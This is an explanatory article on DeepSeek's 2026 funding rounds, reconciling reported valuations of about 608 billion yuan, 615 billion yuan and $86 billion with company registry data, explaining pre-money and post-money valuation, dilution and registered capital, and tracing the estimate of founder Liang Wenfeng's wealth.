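# DeepSeek's valuation of roughly $86 billion after its second 2026 funding round, and Liang Wenfeng's fortune

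## DeepSeek, Liang Wenfeng and how a private company is valued

DeepSeek, an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, China, first sold shares to outside investors in June 2026 and did so again in the autumn. After the second sale, some reports valued the company at about 608 to 615 billion yuan and others at about $86 billion, which was somewhat less at the exchange rate of the time. Several reports put the fortune of its founder, Liang Wenfeng, at $55 billion. Each company valuation is the price investors paid per new share multiplied by the total number of shares. The $55 billion is a publisher's estimate, based mainly on a valuation of DeepSeek and the percentage of the company that Liang owns.

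DeepSeek published none of these numbers. 金融界's *曝DeepSeek第二轮融资1055亿元* (2026) attributes the upper yuan figure, 615.5 billion, to The Information, an American technology news site, and 钛媒体's *DeepSeek千亿融资曝光* attributes the same amount to unnamed people. *DeepSeek Founder Liang Wenfeng Is Now Worth $55 Billion* (Faisal, 2026) calls the $86 billion an "implied valuation" and takes the $55 billion from the Bloomberg Billionaires Index, a regularly updated ranking of the world's richest people. DeepSeek did not respond to requests for comment.

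The $55 billion estimate of Liang's fortune appeared in many places within a day, which makes it look better supported than it is. The reports most likely all repeat a single calculation. Коммерсантъ's *Состояние основателя DeepSeek выросло до $55 млрд* (2026) credits The Straits Times, while Куликова's *Состояние основателя DeepSeek выросло до $55 млрд* credits Bloomberg. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng is world’s richest creator of AI models* (2026) had already carried Bloomberg's previous estimate, $36 billion, in July.

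### DeepSeek and its founder

DeepSeek began inside High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that trades shares with machine-learning models. In April 2023, High-Flyer announced that it would expand beyond investing and "explore the essence of AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches human abilities in all areas). A month later it set up DeepSeek as an independent research group with Liang at its head, according to *How DeepSeek’s millennial cofounder went from lowkey math geek* (Lazarus, 2025).

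The fund had money and, unusually for a Chinese firm, high-end chips. Its portfolio had passed $13 billion by the end of 2021, though it later lost money after regulatory crackdowns and reportedly managed about $8 billion by early 2025. Accounts differ slightly on when the chip buying began. Lazarus dates High-Flyer's first purchases of Nvidia processors to 2019. Ma (2025), in *Meet the hedge fund manager who founded DeepSeek*, cites a Financial Times report that Liang bought thousands of them from 2021 as a side project, which acquaintances took for a hobby. Either way, he was buying before the United States restricted sales of such chips to China, and his company became one of the few in China with more than 10,000 of them.

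Few people outside China had heard of DeepSeek until January 2025, when its chatbot became the top-rated free app in Apple's American store. The company claimed to have built the underlying model in two months for less than $6 million. Some experts thought the claim was exaggerated or false, but investors feared that good AI might need far less hardware than they had assumed, and Nvidia's shares fell 17% in a day. DeepSeek also lets any developer use and modify its models freely, while OpenAI keeps its leading models closed. Liang told an interviewer in 2024 that the company loses little by publishing its work and that doing so attracts talent. Fortune (2026) reported that in at least one meeting with investors he pledged to keep developing open models and to pursue AGI, with making money a lesser concern.

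For its first three years DeepSeek took no outside investment. High-Flyer paid for everything from its own balance sheet, as The Next Web's *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* describes, and in 2024 Liang said he had no plans to raise money in the short term. 虎嗅网's *DeepSeek融资1000亿，距离上市更近一步* (2026) attributes his change of mind largely to the difficulty of keeping staff. Larger companies were hiring DeepSeek's researchers away; in the technical report for its V4 model, released in April 2026, asterisks marked ten of the nearly 300 authors as having left. Those who stayed held options, which are rights to acquire shares on set terms, but no outsider had ever bought a DeepSeek share, so nobody could tell them how much the options were worth compared with a rival's salary offer. The company was also planning its own data centers, which High-Flyer would have struggled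 to afford alone. Selling shares would bring in cash and also put a market price on the options.

Liang was born in 1985 and grew up in Zhanjiang, on China's southern coast; Hindustan Times' *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s wealth hits $55 billion after fresh funding* (2026) gives his home village as Mililing. He entered Zhejiang University at 17, studied electronics and communication engineering, and took a master's degree there in 2010. He had begun trading with two classmates during the global financial crisis. In 2013 he opened an investment firm called Jacobi, after the German mathematician, and two years later he founded High-Flyer with friends from university. Colleagues describe him as a reserved man who works closely on the research and cares little about clothes. He founded DeepSeek, is its chief executive, and still owned about two-thirds of it after the second round.

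### How a company without traded shares gets a price

A listed company's market capitalization is its latest share price multiplied by its number of shares, and it changes throughout the day as the shares trade. Shares in a private company may not change hands for years. Investors usually set their price in a funding round, when the company issues new shares and a small group agrees to pay a certain amount for them. That price stands until the next deal, even if the company's circumstances change in the meantime.

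The press often sets the two kinds of figure side by side. *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) ranked DeepSeek after its first round above MiniMax, at $17.7 billion, and Moonshot AI, at $30 billion. MiniMax's figure was its closing value on the Hong Kong exchange the previous day, while Moonshot AI's was a valuation. The comparison is reasonable as a rough ranking, but thousands of people can sell MiniMax shares every day if they think the price is too high, which DeepSeek's investors could not do with their stakes.

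There is even less evidence of a private company's value before its first funding round. 凤凰网's *暴涨3850%，梁文锋财富增速全球第一，新富豪们都在拼技术* (2026) puts DeepSeek's value in 2025 at about 7.2 billion yuan and its growth over the following year at about 69-fold. The later value was the one under negotiation for the second round. The 2025 value must have been a guess, because no outside investor had yet bought shares, and much of the 69-fold rise may be due to that guess being too low.

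In a hypothetical example, a company has 100 shares, all owned by its founder. It issues 25 new shares to investors for 50 million yuan.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Price per share | 50 million ÷ 25 | 2 million yuan |
| Pre-money valuation | 100 existing shares × 2 million | 200 million yuan |
| Post-money valuation | 125 shares × 2 million | 250 million yuan |
| Investors' share | 25 ÷ 125 | 20% |
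| Founder's share | 100 ÷ 125 | 80% |

The *pre-money valuation* is the value of the company just before the new money comes in, calculated as the price per share times the number of existing shares. The *post-money valuation* is the pre-money valuation plus the new money. It also equals the new money divided by the fraction of the company it buys (50 million ÷ 0.20 = 250 million), so outsiders who know the amount raised and the percentage sold can calculate it without a share count.

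The founder's stake has fallen from 100% to 80%, though he has sold nothing. This is *dilution*, the fall in an existing owner's percentage when a company issues new shares to others. It need not make him poorer, since he still has his 100 shares, each now priced at 2 million yuan. His concern is how many shares the company must issue to raise the 50 million. If the investors had paid only 1 million a share, they would have received 50 shares, the founder's stake would have fallen to 67%, and the post-money valuation would have been 150 million.

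DeepSeek's first round fits the same pattern. One of Jiang's sources gave a post-money valuation of about 400 billion yuan after the company had raised around 50 billion, which implies a pre-money valuation of about 350 billion, the figure 虎嗅网 reports. At the exchange rate Jiang used, the pre-money and post-money valuations come to about $52 billion and $59 billion. The Next Web, citing Reuters, gave the valuation as "between $52bn and $59bn". The two ends match the pre-money and post-money figures so closely that the range may reflect only the two definitions, not uncertainty about what DeepSeek was worth. 凤凰网 mislabels $52 billion as the post-money valuation.

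The valuation also depends on which shares are counted. At the time of the first round, DeepSeek set aside an extra 5% for staff options, worth about 17.5 billion yuan at that round's price. 虎嗅网 calculates that including this 5% raises the pre-money valuation from 350 billion yuan to about 367.5 billion, though the price per share stays the same.

A post-money valuation rises with every yuan invested, even if the share price doesn't change, so valuations from different rounds need to be compared carefully. Suppose the invented company later sells another 25 shares at 3 million yuan each. Its new pre-money valuation is 125 × 3 million, or 375 million yuan, and its post-money valuation is 450 million. A headline could truthfully report that the valuation had more than doubled, from 200 million before the first round to 450 million after the second, but the share price has risen by only half.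 Dividing the new round's pre-money valuation by the old round's post-money valuation gives the change in share price even if the number of shares is unknown. Here, 375 ÷ 250 = 1.5, a 50% rise.

This makes a large difference for DeepSeek. Faisal reports that the valuation rose by more than 70% in about five months, from about $50 billion to $86 billion. If the second round's pre-money valuation was 500 billion yuan, as 虎嗅网 reports, and the first round's post-money valuation was about 400 billion yuan, the share price rose by about a quarter, or slightly less if the 400 billion excludes staff options. Much of the remaining increase is the money investors put in, which the post-money figure includes.

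### What the company registry records

Chinese companies also have a *registered capital*, an amount listed in the public registry. Each owner's portion of it shows their share of the company. The registered capital is usually far smaller than what investors have paid. If the invented company started with a registered capital of 1 million yuan, each of its 100 shares would account for 10,000 yuan. Issuing 25 more shares would raise the registered capital to 1.25 million yuan, and the registry would list the investors with 250,000 yuan of it. The other 49.75 million yuan they paid would also go to the company but wouldn't count as registered capital.

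Anyone who looks up the entry can therefore work out that the investors own 20%, but they cannot calculate the share price or the valuation, because the entry does not include the 50 million. Likewise, registry filings show that Liang's stake in DeepSeek fell from 81.65% to 67.4%, but the amounts raised and the valuations come from people who spoke to reporters.

### Why a valuation is neither cash nor an offer

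After its first sale, the invented company is valued at 250 million yuan and has received 50 million. The other 200 million comes from applying the price of the 25 new shares to the 100 old ones, which were not part of the sale. DeepSeek's proportions are similar. Its two rounds raised about 150 billion yuan in total, roughly a quarter of its valuation of just over 600 billion, and it will have spent some of that money already. If Liang had instead sold some of his own shares at the same price, reporters could have published the same price per share, but DeepSeek would have received nothing.

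Nobody has offered 250 million yuan for the whole invented company, either. Its investors wanted only 25 shares at 2 million each. A founder who tried to sell the other 100 would need buyers for four times as many, and he might have to accept a lower price, particularly if people took the sale as a sign that he had lost faith in the business. A buyer who wanted control, however, might pay more than 2 million a share. The price of 25 shares does not show whether a larger stake would sell for more or less per share.

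According to 凤凰网, the outside investors in DeepSeek's first round got no votes and may not sell their shares for five years, while Liang has nearly all of the voting power. A valuation applies the price investors paid on restrictive terms to Liang's shares too, with no adjustment for control. That might understate what his stake would fetch from a buyer who wanted to run DeepSeek, if he were ever willing to sell. The company is preparing for a stock market listing in 2027, which would at least replace the occasional negotiated price with a daily one.

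Estimating a founder's wealth from a company's valuation also requires knowing how much of the company he still owns. 凤凰网 gives the example of Zhu Yiming of the memory-chip maker ChangXin, whose market value for a time exceeded that of Tencent, the owner of WeChat. After many rounds of dilution, Zhu held about 2.66% of ChangXin.

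## How the second round grew from 50 billion to 105.5 billion yuan

Investors had paid for their first-round shares by June 17, 2026, and by mid-July DeepSeek was in talks with other investors about a second round.

### The first round

News of the first round came out in April, when DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, reported that Tencent and Alibaba were discussing a $20 billion deal with DeepSeek. In May it reported that the company was seeking $7 billion. In June DeepSeek raised over 50 billion yuan at a valuation above $50 billion, according to *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise* (Li, 2026) in the same newspaper. The $20 billion was presumably also a valuation, since DeepSeek raised far less than that. If so, the valuation more than doubled in two months.

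Sources largely agree on the amount raised. The Business Times' *China's DeepSeek closes over 50 billion yuan funding with unusual deal structure* (2026) attributes the figure of "over 50 billion" yuan to The Information, and later accounts put the amount at about 51 billion. According to Yicai's *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？* (2026), the commercial company database Tianyancha had already listed that figure on June 15.

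Reports disagreed more about the valuation. In July, AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* (2026), a Reuters story, set out the evidence. In August, *报道：DeepSeek重启融资，投前估值5000亿元*, from the business magazine Caijing (财经), and TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly reopens talks on a RMB50 billion second funding round* (2026) looked back on the first round.

| First-round valuation, in yuan | What kind of figure | Where it appears |
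|---|---|---|
| About 330 billion | Post-money | Yicai |
| Above 350 billion | Not specified | 财经, TechNode |
| 350.88 billion | Calculated from a stock-exchange filing | AsiaOne |
| 350 to 400 billion | Post-money | Reuters in June, cited by AsiaOne |

The 350.88 billion yuan figure is the best documented. On July 16 Anhui Korrun, a listed Chinese luggage maker, disclosed that it had put 40 million yuan into a fund run by the investment firm Monolith. The fund had paid 2.9 billion yuan for 0.8265% of DeepSeek, which implies a valuation of 350.88 billion. Another listed company, Jiuan Medical, reported investing 750 million yuan for about 0.21%. That implies about 357 billion, or between 349 and 366 billion given the rounded percentage, which is consistent with Korrun's filing.

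A figure calculated this way is normally a post-money valuation. Based on the filings, DeepSeek would then be worth about 351 billion yuan after the round, while one of the South China Morning Post's sources put it at about 400 billion. The gap is roughly the size of the round. The fund may have calculated its percentage from the number of shares that existed before the round, but the filings do not show whether it did. According to AsiaOne, they also do not specify whether the investors bought new or existing shares, or what rights came with them.

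The share price rose about 25% in the second round if the first round ended at a valuation of 400 billion yuan, but about 43%, the figure 财经 gives, if it ended at 350 billion.

### Talks, a pause and a restart

The second round became public on July 15. Jiang (2026), in *China’s DeepSeek eyes US$70b valuation in new talks weeks after first round*, reported that DeepSeek was discussing a pre-money valuation of around $70 billion with investors. One source said DeepSeek had limited the first round to a few selected backers and that others still wanted to invest. Another said the talks were at an early stage and the valuation could change. Reuters reported the same day that the company planned to raise up to 50 billion yuan. *DeepSeek reportedly to raise fresh capital at $74 billion valuation* (Reuters, 2026) put the valuation at about 500 billion yuan, citing two people with knowledge of the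 plan.

Less than two weeks later the talks stopped. Remarks attributed to Liang, apparently from a leaked record of a meeting with investors, had spread widely on Chinese social media. They covered DeepSeek's reliance on Nvidia chips and how far China trailed the United States in AI. *DeepSeek pauses fundraising after founder's leaked comments go viral* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the suspension on July 26. *DeepSeek reportedly pauses second funding round amid market and geopolitical scrutiny* (Hsiao, 2026) says the company told prospective investors verbally. Some investors on the waiting list told the magazine 财经 they had heard only that the signing was on hold. 财经 also cites a report that Liang's annoyance at the posts was one of the reasons. None of these accounts mentions a dispute over price.

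On August 5, 财经 reported, citing several people involved in the deal, that DeepSeek had reopened the round after a short pause, on the same terms of 50 billion yuan at a pre-money valuation of about 500 billion, with signing planned for late August. This time, both the company and the investors already involved wanted to keep it quiet. They may have kept it from other investors too, since some firms that had been seeking a place in the round said nobody had told them about the restart. TechNode pointed out the same day that this was still a reported discussion and that neither the terms nor the timing were final.

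The target had still not changed at the end of August. China Money Network's *DeepSeek Nears $7.4 Billion Funding Round at $74 Billion Valuation* (2026) summarizes reports by The Wall Street Journal and the South China Morning Post that the company was close to completing a round of about 50 billion yuan and expected to finish that month. The round did not close in August, but DeepSeek had begun to prepare the paperwork. Hangzhou Chengyan, the partnership that would hold the new investors' stake, dates from that month.

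### The target doubles

The round next drew wide coverage on October 22, when Bloomberg reported its size as 100 billion yuan, or about $15 billion, citing people familiar with the talks. EconoTimes' *Bloomberg Reports DeepSeek Round at 100 Billion Yuan, About Twice June Raise* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately verify this. Shanghai Securities News, a Chinese financial newspaper, gave the same figure, citing a single source who said the round had grown from an initial 50 billion. Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026), which relays that report, adds that market sources expected the deal to be final within days. According to 金融界, The Information reported the same day that DeepSeek had already completed the round. The sources may have meant different things by "completed", because investors can agree on their amounts well before they sign or pay.

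Taken together, two accounts have the fundraising target rising from 50 billion yuan to 80 billion and then to 100 billion. Yicai reports a starting target of 50 billion and two increases, to about 100 billion, but doesn't give the intermediate figure. EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Financing Reaches 100 Billion Yuan After Fundraising Goal Rises* (2026) reports that the target rose from 80 billion yuan (about $12 billion at October's exchange rate) to 100 billion before the round closed. Shanghai Securities News and DoNews' *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (2026) report only that the target doubled.

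On October 30 The Information put the final amount at 105.5 billion yuan, from nearly 30 investors. The figures of 50, 80 and 100 billion were successive targets for this round, so adding them together would count the same money several times. Yicai puts the total for both rounds at about 156.5 billion, with 51 billion from the first and 105.5 billion from the second. In August 财经 wrote that DeepSeek would raise more than 100 billion yuan, but it meant both rounds together, at about 50 billion each. In October 100 billion was the target for the second round alone.

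### Why DeepSeek raised more

An investor who took part in the first round told 财经 that would-be backers had expressed interest in putting in more than 100 billion yuan, of which DeepSeek took about 50 billion. The remaining 50 billion or more would have been enough to fill the second round at its original size. Existing backers also wanted to buy more.

Claims like this deserve some caution because expressions of interest aren't binding, and people who own shares or are raising money to buy them benefit if others think places are scarce. But DeepSeek went on to raise twice its original target while its reported pre-money valuation stayed at roughly 500 billion yuan. If demand had been weak, the company would probably have had to lower the price to sell so many shares.

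Investor demand allowed DeepSeek to raise more money, but the company could have sold shares at a higher price instead. Since it accepted more dilution, it must have wanted the extra cash. At a pre-money valuation of 500 billion yuan, a round of 50 billion would have given the new investors about 9% of DeepSeek, while 105.5 billion gave them about 17%.

According to DoNews, The Information reported that DeepSeek raised more because the price of Nvidia's high-end chips kept rising and because it wanted protection in case the AI boom turned out to be a bubble. A company with several years' money in the bank does not need to go back to investors just after they have become reluctant to invest. Investors' opinions can change quickly even without a crash. 财经 reports that intermediaries had trouble finding buyers for shares in DeepSeek's rival Moonshot AI in June. After Moonshot released a well-received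 model, some sellers of existing shares raised their prices.

DeepSeek's plans also require a lot of hardware. It is building a large data center at Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia, and China Money Network reports that it intends to add about 1 gigawatt of computing capacity. Global Times relays an industry analyst's estimate that DeepSeek is already training a model with more than 2 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns from data. The analyst expected most leading Chinese models to reach 5 to 8 trillion in 2027, which could multiply spending on computing several times. These needs did not arise suddenly between August and October, so they explain why DeepSeek would want 100 billion yuan better than they explain why it first asked for 50 billion. The rise in chip prices fits the timing better, though nobody has published how much of the round's increase it accounts for.

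### Who could get in

Even after the target doubled, some interested investors could not get shares. A person close to the deal told STAR Market Daily that first-round investors had priority (*DeepSeek，千亿融资落地*, 2026). At least four investment firms, including Monolith, took part in both rounds.

DeepSeek also screened the new investors. It looked for companies whose business could complement its own, and it reviewed the names that fund managers submitted. It rejected one prospective investor that several managers had competed to bring into their funds. Some of the industrial companies it approved had to invest indirectly, as limited partners who supplied money to an investment firm's fund without managing it. The fund then put the money into DeepSeek's holding partnership.

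According to STAR Market Daily, one state-owned investor could not take part because its own rule barred it from entering such structures. Some would-be investors worked out their likely returns after taxes and other costs and decided to wait. Investors who asked for better terms through their fund managers mostly heard that there was no room to negotiate. Those who invested received relatively little information about the company.

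DeepSeek offered the shares on non-negotiable terms to buyers it had approved, at roughly the price reported in July, rather than selling them to the highest bidder. The long queue of investors suggests that it could have charged some of them more. But an investor who wanted to do business with DeepSeek, or to support a Chinese AI company, might accept a price that was hard to justify on financial grounds alone. STAR Market Daily found both motives common among the participants, and the investors focused on returns paid the most attention to the valuation.

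### What the registry confirms

The round finally appeared in public records in November. On the 19th, Chinese newspapers reported that DeepSeek's operating company had recently updated its company registry entry. Its registered capital had risen by about 21.1%, from about 16.45 million yuan to 19.92 million, and Hangzhou Chengyan had become a shareholder. The partnership's own entry listed 31 new partners and the percentage each had contributed. Its general partner is a company 99% owned by Liang.

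These are the best-established facts about the second round. They show that the company issued new capital, who the investors are, and in what proportions they invested. They do not include the price. The partnership's registered contributions total 3.44 billion yuan, only about a thirtieth of the reported round.

The 105.5 billion yuan figure comes from people who spoke to The Information. Many other outlets have repeated it, but they add little corroboration because 金融界 and DoNews both credit The Information, and Yicai attributes the figure to unspecified media reports.

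The reported 105.5 billion yuan can be checked against the registry, which lists Tencent's share of the partnership as 9.5653% and that of Boyu Capital, a Chinese investment firm, as 3.3479%. On October 30, before the registry change came to light, The Information's sources had put the two firms' investments at 10 billion and 3.5 billion yuan. Dividing each investment by the matching share gives a total of about 104.5 billion yuan, within 1% of the reported figure. The battery maker CATL invested through three funds, so the 31 new partners represent at most 29 separate investors, which is consistent with the "nearly 30" that The Information reported. The registered capital rose by 21.1%, and 105.5 billion is also 21.1% of a pre-money valuation of 500 billion.

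So many matches are unlikely to be a coincidence, and the people who spoke to The Information very probably had seen the real list of investors. But the percentages would be the same if all the reported sums, including the valuation, were too high or too low by the same factor. Payment records or a statement from the company could rule that out.

DeepSeek has issued no such statement. It never announced the first round, and as a private company it does not routinely have to disclose its fundraising. It did not answer 财经's questions in August. In October it did not comment to Global Times, and DeepSeek's news page carried nothing about the round. On November 20, after the registry change, Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) reported that the company had not yet revealed any details.

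## Why the valuation is given as 608 billion yuan, 615 billion yuan and $86 billion

Reports from autumn 2026 value DeepSeek after its second round at 615.5 billion yuan, 607.8 billion yuan or about $86 billion. The yuan figures are close, but the dollar figure is 5 to 7% below them, and the exchange rate does not explain the gap. The company registry and the reported size of Tencent's investment point to a post-money valuation of 605.5 billion yuan, or nearly $91 billion. The $86 billion figure probably comes from rounding the amount raised down to 100 billion yuan before calculating the valuation.

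### Where the three figures came from

The Information published the highest figure on October 30, in a report that also put the round at 105.5 billion yuan. 金融界 summarized the report as saying the valuation had passed 615.5 billion yuan, but didn't specify whether that was pre-money or post-money. Three weeks later Securities Times, a Chinese financial newspaper, cited people familiar with the deal and gave a post-money valuation of about 615.5 billion yuan, according to 凤凰网. The newspaper may have had its own sources, but it put the amount raised at 100 to 105.5 billion yuan, and the top of that range matches The Information's number. *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郭, 2026) credits the figure to media reports of October 30.

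The 607.8 billion yuan figure comes from now財經's *AI丨DeepSeek最新估值或達6078億元人民幣*, a short item from the Hong Kong Economic Journal published after the registry change. The Journal cited unnamed market sources for both the valuation and the 105.5 billion yuan raised. It gave no calculation and wrote in the headline only that the valuation "may" have reached that level.

The $86 billion figure spread on November 24, together with the new estimate of Liang's wealth. Hindustan Times attributes the valuation to "estimates", while Faisal bases it on the roughly 100 billion yuan ($15 billion) that DeepSeek had raised. Reports of both yuan valuations gave the amount raised as 105.5 billion yuan.

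### The exchange rate

On October 30 金融界 converted $15 billion into 100.153 billion yuan, a rate of 6.68 yuan to the dollar. The rate had hardly changed by November 24, when Коммерсантъ listed 82.15 roubles per dollar and 12.27 roubles per yuan, which implies 6.70 yuan to the dollar.

| Published valuation | Converted at 6.68 | Converted at 6.70 |
|---|---|---|
| 615.5 billion yuan | $92.1 billion | $91.9 billion |
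| 607.8 billion yuan | $91.0 billion | $90.7 billion |
| $86 billion | 574 billion yuan | 576 billion yuan |

Converting 607.8 billion yuan to $86 billion requires an exchange rate of 7.07 yuan to the dollar, and converting 615.5 billion yuan requires 7.16. Reports on the first round used about 6.76, which would make 607.8 billion yuan about $90 billion, so an out-of-date exchange rate does not explain the difference either.

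Some published conversions are in Singapore dollars, not US dollars. Коммерсантъ gives the 100 billion yuan raised as $19.37 billion, which would mean only 5.16 yuan to the dollar. Its source was The Straits Times, a Singapore newspaper, so the amount is almost certainly in Singapore dollars. The "$67b" in the headline of AsiaOne's July story is also in Singapore dollars and equals about 52 billion US dollars.

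### Rebuilding the valuation from the registry

The registry doesn't list a share price, but one investor's payment is enough to calculate it. 凤凰网 reports that DeepSeek's registered capital rose by 3,471,211 yuan, from 16,447,496 yuan to 19,918,707 yuan. The increase is 17.43% of the new total, so the buyers in the second round received 17.43% of the company. Many news reports give 21.1%, which is the same increase divided by the old total. Liang's reported stake is consistent with the 17.43% figure. If he bought nothing in the round, his 81.65% stake would have been diluted by 17.43%, to 67.42%, which is the stake 凤凰网 reports.

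Tencent invested through the holding partnership, so its share of the new capital can be calculated from the partners' registered contributions, which total 3,438,979,000 yuan. 钛媒体 reports that the partnership owns 17.265% of DeepSeek, which corresponds to 3,438,979 yuan of DeepSeek's registered capital. Each 1,000 yuan contributed to the partnership therefore represents exactly 1 yuan of DeepSeek's registered capital, and Tencent's registered contribution of 328,949,000 yuan represents 328,949 yuan.

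The Information's sources said Tencent paid 10 billion yuan. Dividing that by 328,949 gives a price of about 30,400 yuan per yuan of registered capital, which can be applied to the whole company.

| | Registered capital (yuan) | Value at about 30,400 yuan each |
|---|---|---|
| Before the round | 16,447,496 | 500.0 billion yuan (pre-money) |
| Issued in the round | 3,471,211 | 105.5 billion yuan (amount raised) |
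| After the round | 19,918,707 | 605.5 billion yuan (post-money) |

The calculation reproduces both the reported pre-money valuation and the reported size of the round without using either figure. The match on the round's size, 105.5 billion yuan, is weaker evidence because Tencent's payment and the total come from the same report. The pre-money valuation is a better test because TechNode and others had reported talks at about 500 billion yuan in the summer, well before anyone published what Tencent paid.

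The result is based on the assumptions that Tencent paid exactly 10 billion yuan and that every investor paid the same price. If The Information's sources rounded Tencent's payment to the nearest 100 million yuan, the post-money valuation could be anywhere from about 602.5 to 608.6 billion yuan. That range includes the Hong Kong Economic Journal's figure but not The Information's.

The other investors' contributions narrow down the valuation further. Investors usually agree on round sums for deals of this size, so the right valuation should convert the registry entries into round numbers. The table below applies four possible pre-money valuations to the registered contributions of Tencent, China Mobile's investment arm, the phone maker vivo and the electronics manufacturer Luxshare. The second and third valuations are the published yuan figures minus the 105.5 billion raised. The last is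 based on a raise of exactly 100 billion.

| Pre-money valuation | Tencent | China Mobile | vivo | Luxshare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500.0 billion yuan | 10.00 | 8.00 | 3.00 | 2.90 |
| 502.3 billion yuan | 10.05 | 8.04 | 3.01 | 2.91 |
| 510.0 billion yuan | 10.20 | 8.16 | 3.06 | 2.96 |
| 473.8 billion yuan | 9.48 | 7.58 | 2.84 | 2.75 |

*Payments in billions of yuan.*

Only 500 billion produces round sums. It also agrees with 金融界's account, in which vivo and several other companies invested 1 to 3 billion yuan each, while China Mobile and mostly state-backed institutions invested 2 to 8 billion. The round sums make a small error in the price unlikely. They don't rule out a large one, because halving the price would give 5, 4, 1.5 and 1.45 billion, which are also round enough. But the first-round price in Anhui Korrun's stock-exchange filing makes a second round at half the reported price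 very hard to believe.

The registry also explains why the partnership's stake, which cost about 104.5 billion yuan at Tencent's price, comes to roughly 1 billion less than the reported total for the round. Someone else received another 32,232 yuan of the new capital, or 0.16% of DeepSeek, which would have cost about 980 million yuan at the same price. Together, the two stakes come to about 105.5 billion yuan.

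The buyer may have been China's national AI fund. 郭 reports that the fund invested about 980 million yuan in the first round and was the only investor that did not have to invest through a partnership controlled by Liang. It may have put in the same amount again. None of the reports on the registry change names the buyer, but they mention only one new shareholder, the partnership, so the remaining capital presumably went to an existing shareholder. That shareholder was not Liang, because his stake would then be nearly 67.6%.

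### How $86 billion probably came about

Investors who pay $15 billion for 17.43% of a company value it at $86.1 billion. Bloomberg, apparently the source of the figure, could have done this calculation as soon as the registry entry became public, a few days before November 24. If it did, that would explain why Faisal calls the valuation "implied" and ties it to the amount raised. The same calculation in yuan, 100 billion divided by 17.43%, gives about 574 billion.

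Rounding the amount raised down to $15 billion lowers DeepSeek's valuation by more than $4 billion. 钛媒体 converts 105.5 billion yuan into $15.8 billion, so the rounding removes $0.8 billion. The valuation is 5.74 times the amount raised (1 ÷ 0.1743), which multiplies that error by the same factor. Using $15.8 billion gives a valuation of nearly $91 billion, and about $3 billion of the difference is in Liang's stake.

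Addition also gives $86 billion. 中华网's *梁文锋入选全球富豪榜，一年时间个人净资产从10亿美元飙升至395亿美元* (2026) puts the pre-money valuation under discussion in July at $71 billion, or about 480 billion yuan, and the round raised $15 billion. Dividing $15 billion by 17.43% leaves the same pre-money valuation, and both methods use the rounded $15 billion, so the totals don't show which one Bloomberg used. Division seems more likely, because 中华网 was reporting about 500 billion yuan by August, and anyone adding the two numbers in November would have had to use the older valuation.

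Faisal's article contains another sign that the $86 billion figure was used in further calculations. It values a 0.18% stake held personally by Robin Zeng, the founder of CATL, at $154.6 million, which implies about $86 billion for the whole company. Even allowing for the rounding of 0.18%, the stake's value is too low for a company worth $91 billion.

The lower figure would be right if DeepSeek had raised only 100 billion yuan, and Securities Times allowed for that possibility. But then Tencent would have paid 9.48 billion yuan and vivo 2.84 billion, as the last row of the table shows, and neither looks like a sum that a company would agree to invest. "About 100 billion" is a fair description of 105.5 billion in a headline, but a poor basis for calculating a valuation.

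### The two yuan figures

No source explains the calculation behind either 615.5 or 607.8 billion yuan, and neither figure exactly matches the registry. If the new investors' 17.43% is worth what they paid, they would have paid 107.3 billion yuan at the higher valuation and 105.9 billion at the lower, but both reports gave 105.5 billion.

Subtracting the 105.5 billion yuan raised from 615.5 billion leaves exactly 510 billion, so the figure may come from adding the amount raised to a pre-money valuation of 510 billion. But no other report mentions that valuation, and at that price Tencent's 10 billion yuan would have bought 322,500 yuan of registered capital instead of 328,949. A simpler possibility is that someone got one digit wrong and others copied the mistake. Chinese reports count in units of 100 million yuan, so the valuation calculated from the registry would appear as 6,055 and The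 Information's figure as 6,155. This is a guess that only The Information or its sources could confirm.

Counting the staff options that DeepSeek set aside in June would also raise the valuation, but to well above both published figures. Those options, worth about 17.5 billion yuan at the time, would be worth 22 to 25 billion at the second round's price, and adding them to 605.5 billion gives around 630 billion. A smaller pool of roughly 10 billion yuan would account for 615.5 billion, but nobody has reported one.

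The other figure, 607.8 billion yuan, implies a pre-money valuation of 502.3 billion, an odd number for negotiators to settle on. The 607.8 billion figure looks more like the result of a currency conversion. Someone could have converted 605.5 billion yuan to dollars, rounded the result to $91 billion, and converted it back at 6.68 to get about 607.9 billion. But this works only at an exchange rate very close to 6.68, and with so many possible combinations of rates and rounding, one was likely to come close by chance.

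The difference between the yuan figures hardly matters. The Hong Kong Economic Journal's figure is 0.4% above the valuation calculated from the registry, and The Information's is 1.7% above it. The $86 billion figure is about 5% below it.

### How much of the rise since June is new money

The rise of more than 70% that Faisal reports starts from about $50 billion, a figure from the week the first round closed. Oman Observer's *DeepSeek valued at more than $50 bn after funding round* (2026), a story by the news agency AFP, cites The Wall Street Journal and The Information as both reporting "more than $50 billion".

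The valuation rose by $36 billion to $86 billion, and $15 billion of that increase was cash that investors had just paid in. The other $21 billion came from existing shares, whose total value rose from $50 billion to $71 billion. An investor who bought in June had therefore gained 42% on paper by November, although the valuation rose by about 70%.

The split can be calculated more precisely in yuan from the registry result, but the answer depends on whether DeepSeek was worth about 351 billion yuan after the first round, as Korrun's filing implies, or about 400 billion, as one of Jiang's sources said. Caixin's *DeepSeek Reaches $52 Billion Valuation in Round Backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026) treats the filing's figure as a post-money valuation.

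| | If DeepSeek was worth 351 billion yuan in June | If it was worth 400 billion yuan |
|---|---|---|
| New cash | 105.5 billion | 105.5 billion |
| Higher price for existing shares | 149.1 billion | 100.0 billion |
| Total increase, to 605.5 billion | 254.6 billion | 205.5 billion |
| Increase in the valuation | 73% | 51% |
| Increase in the share price | 42% | 25% |

The first column deserves more weight because it relies on a document that a listed company had to publish, while the second relies on one unnamed person. By that column's figures, Faisal's "more than 70%" is about right for the total, but partly by luck, because the $50 billion is about 4% too low and the $86 billion about 5% too low, and these errors nearly cancel out.

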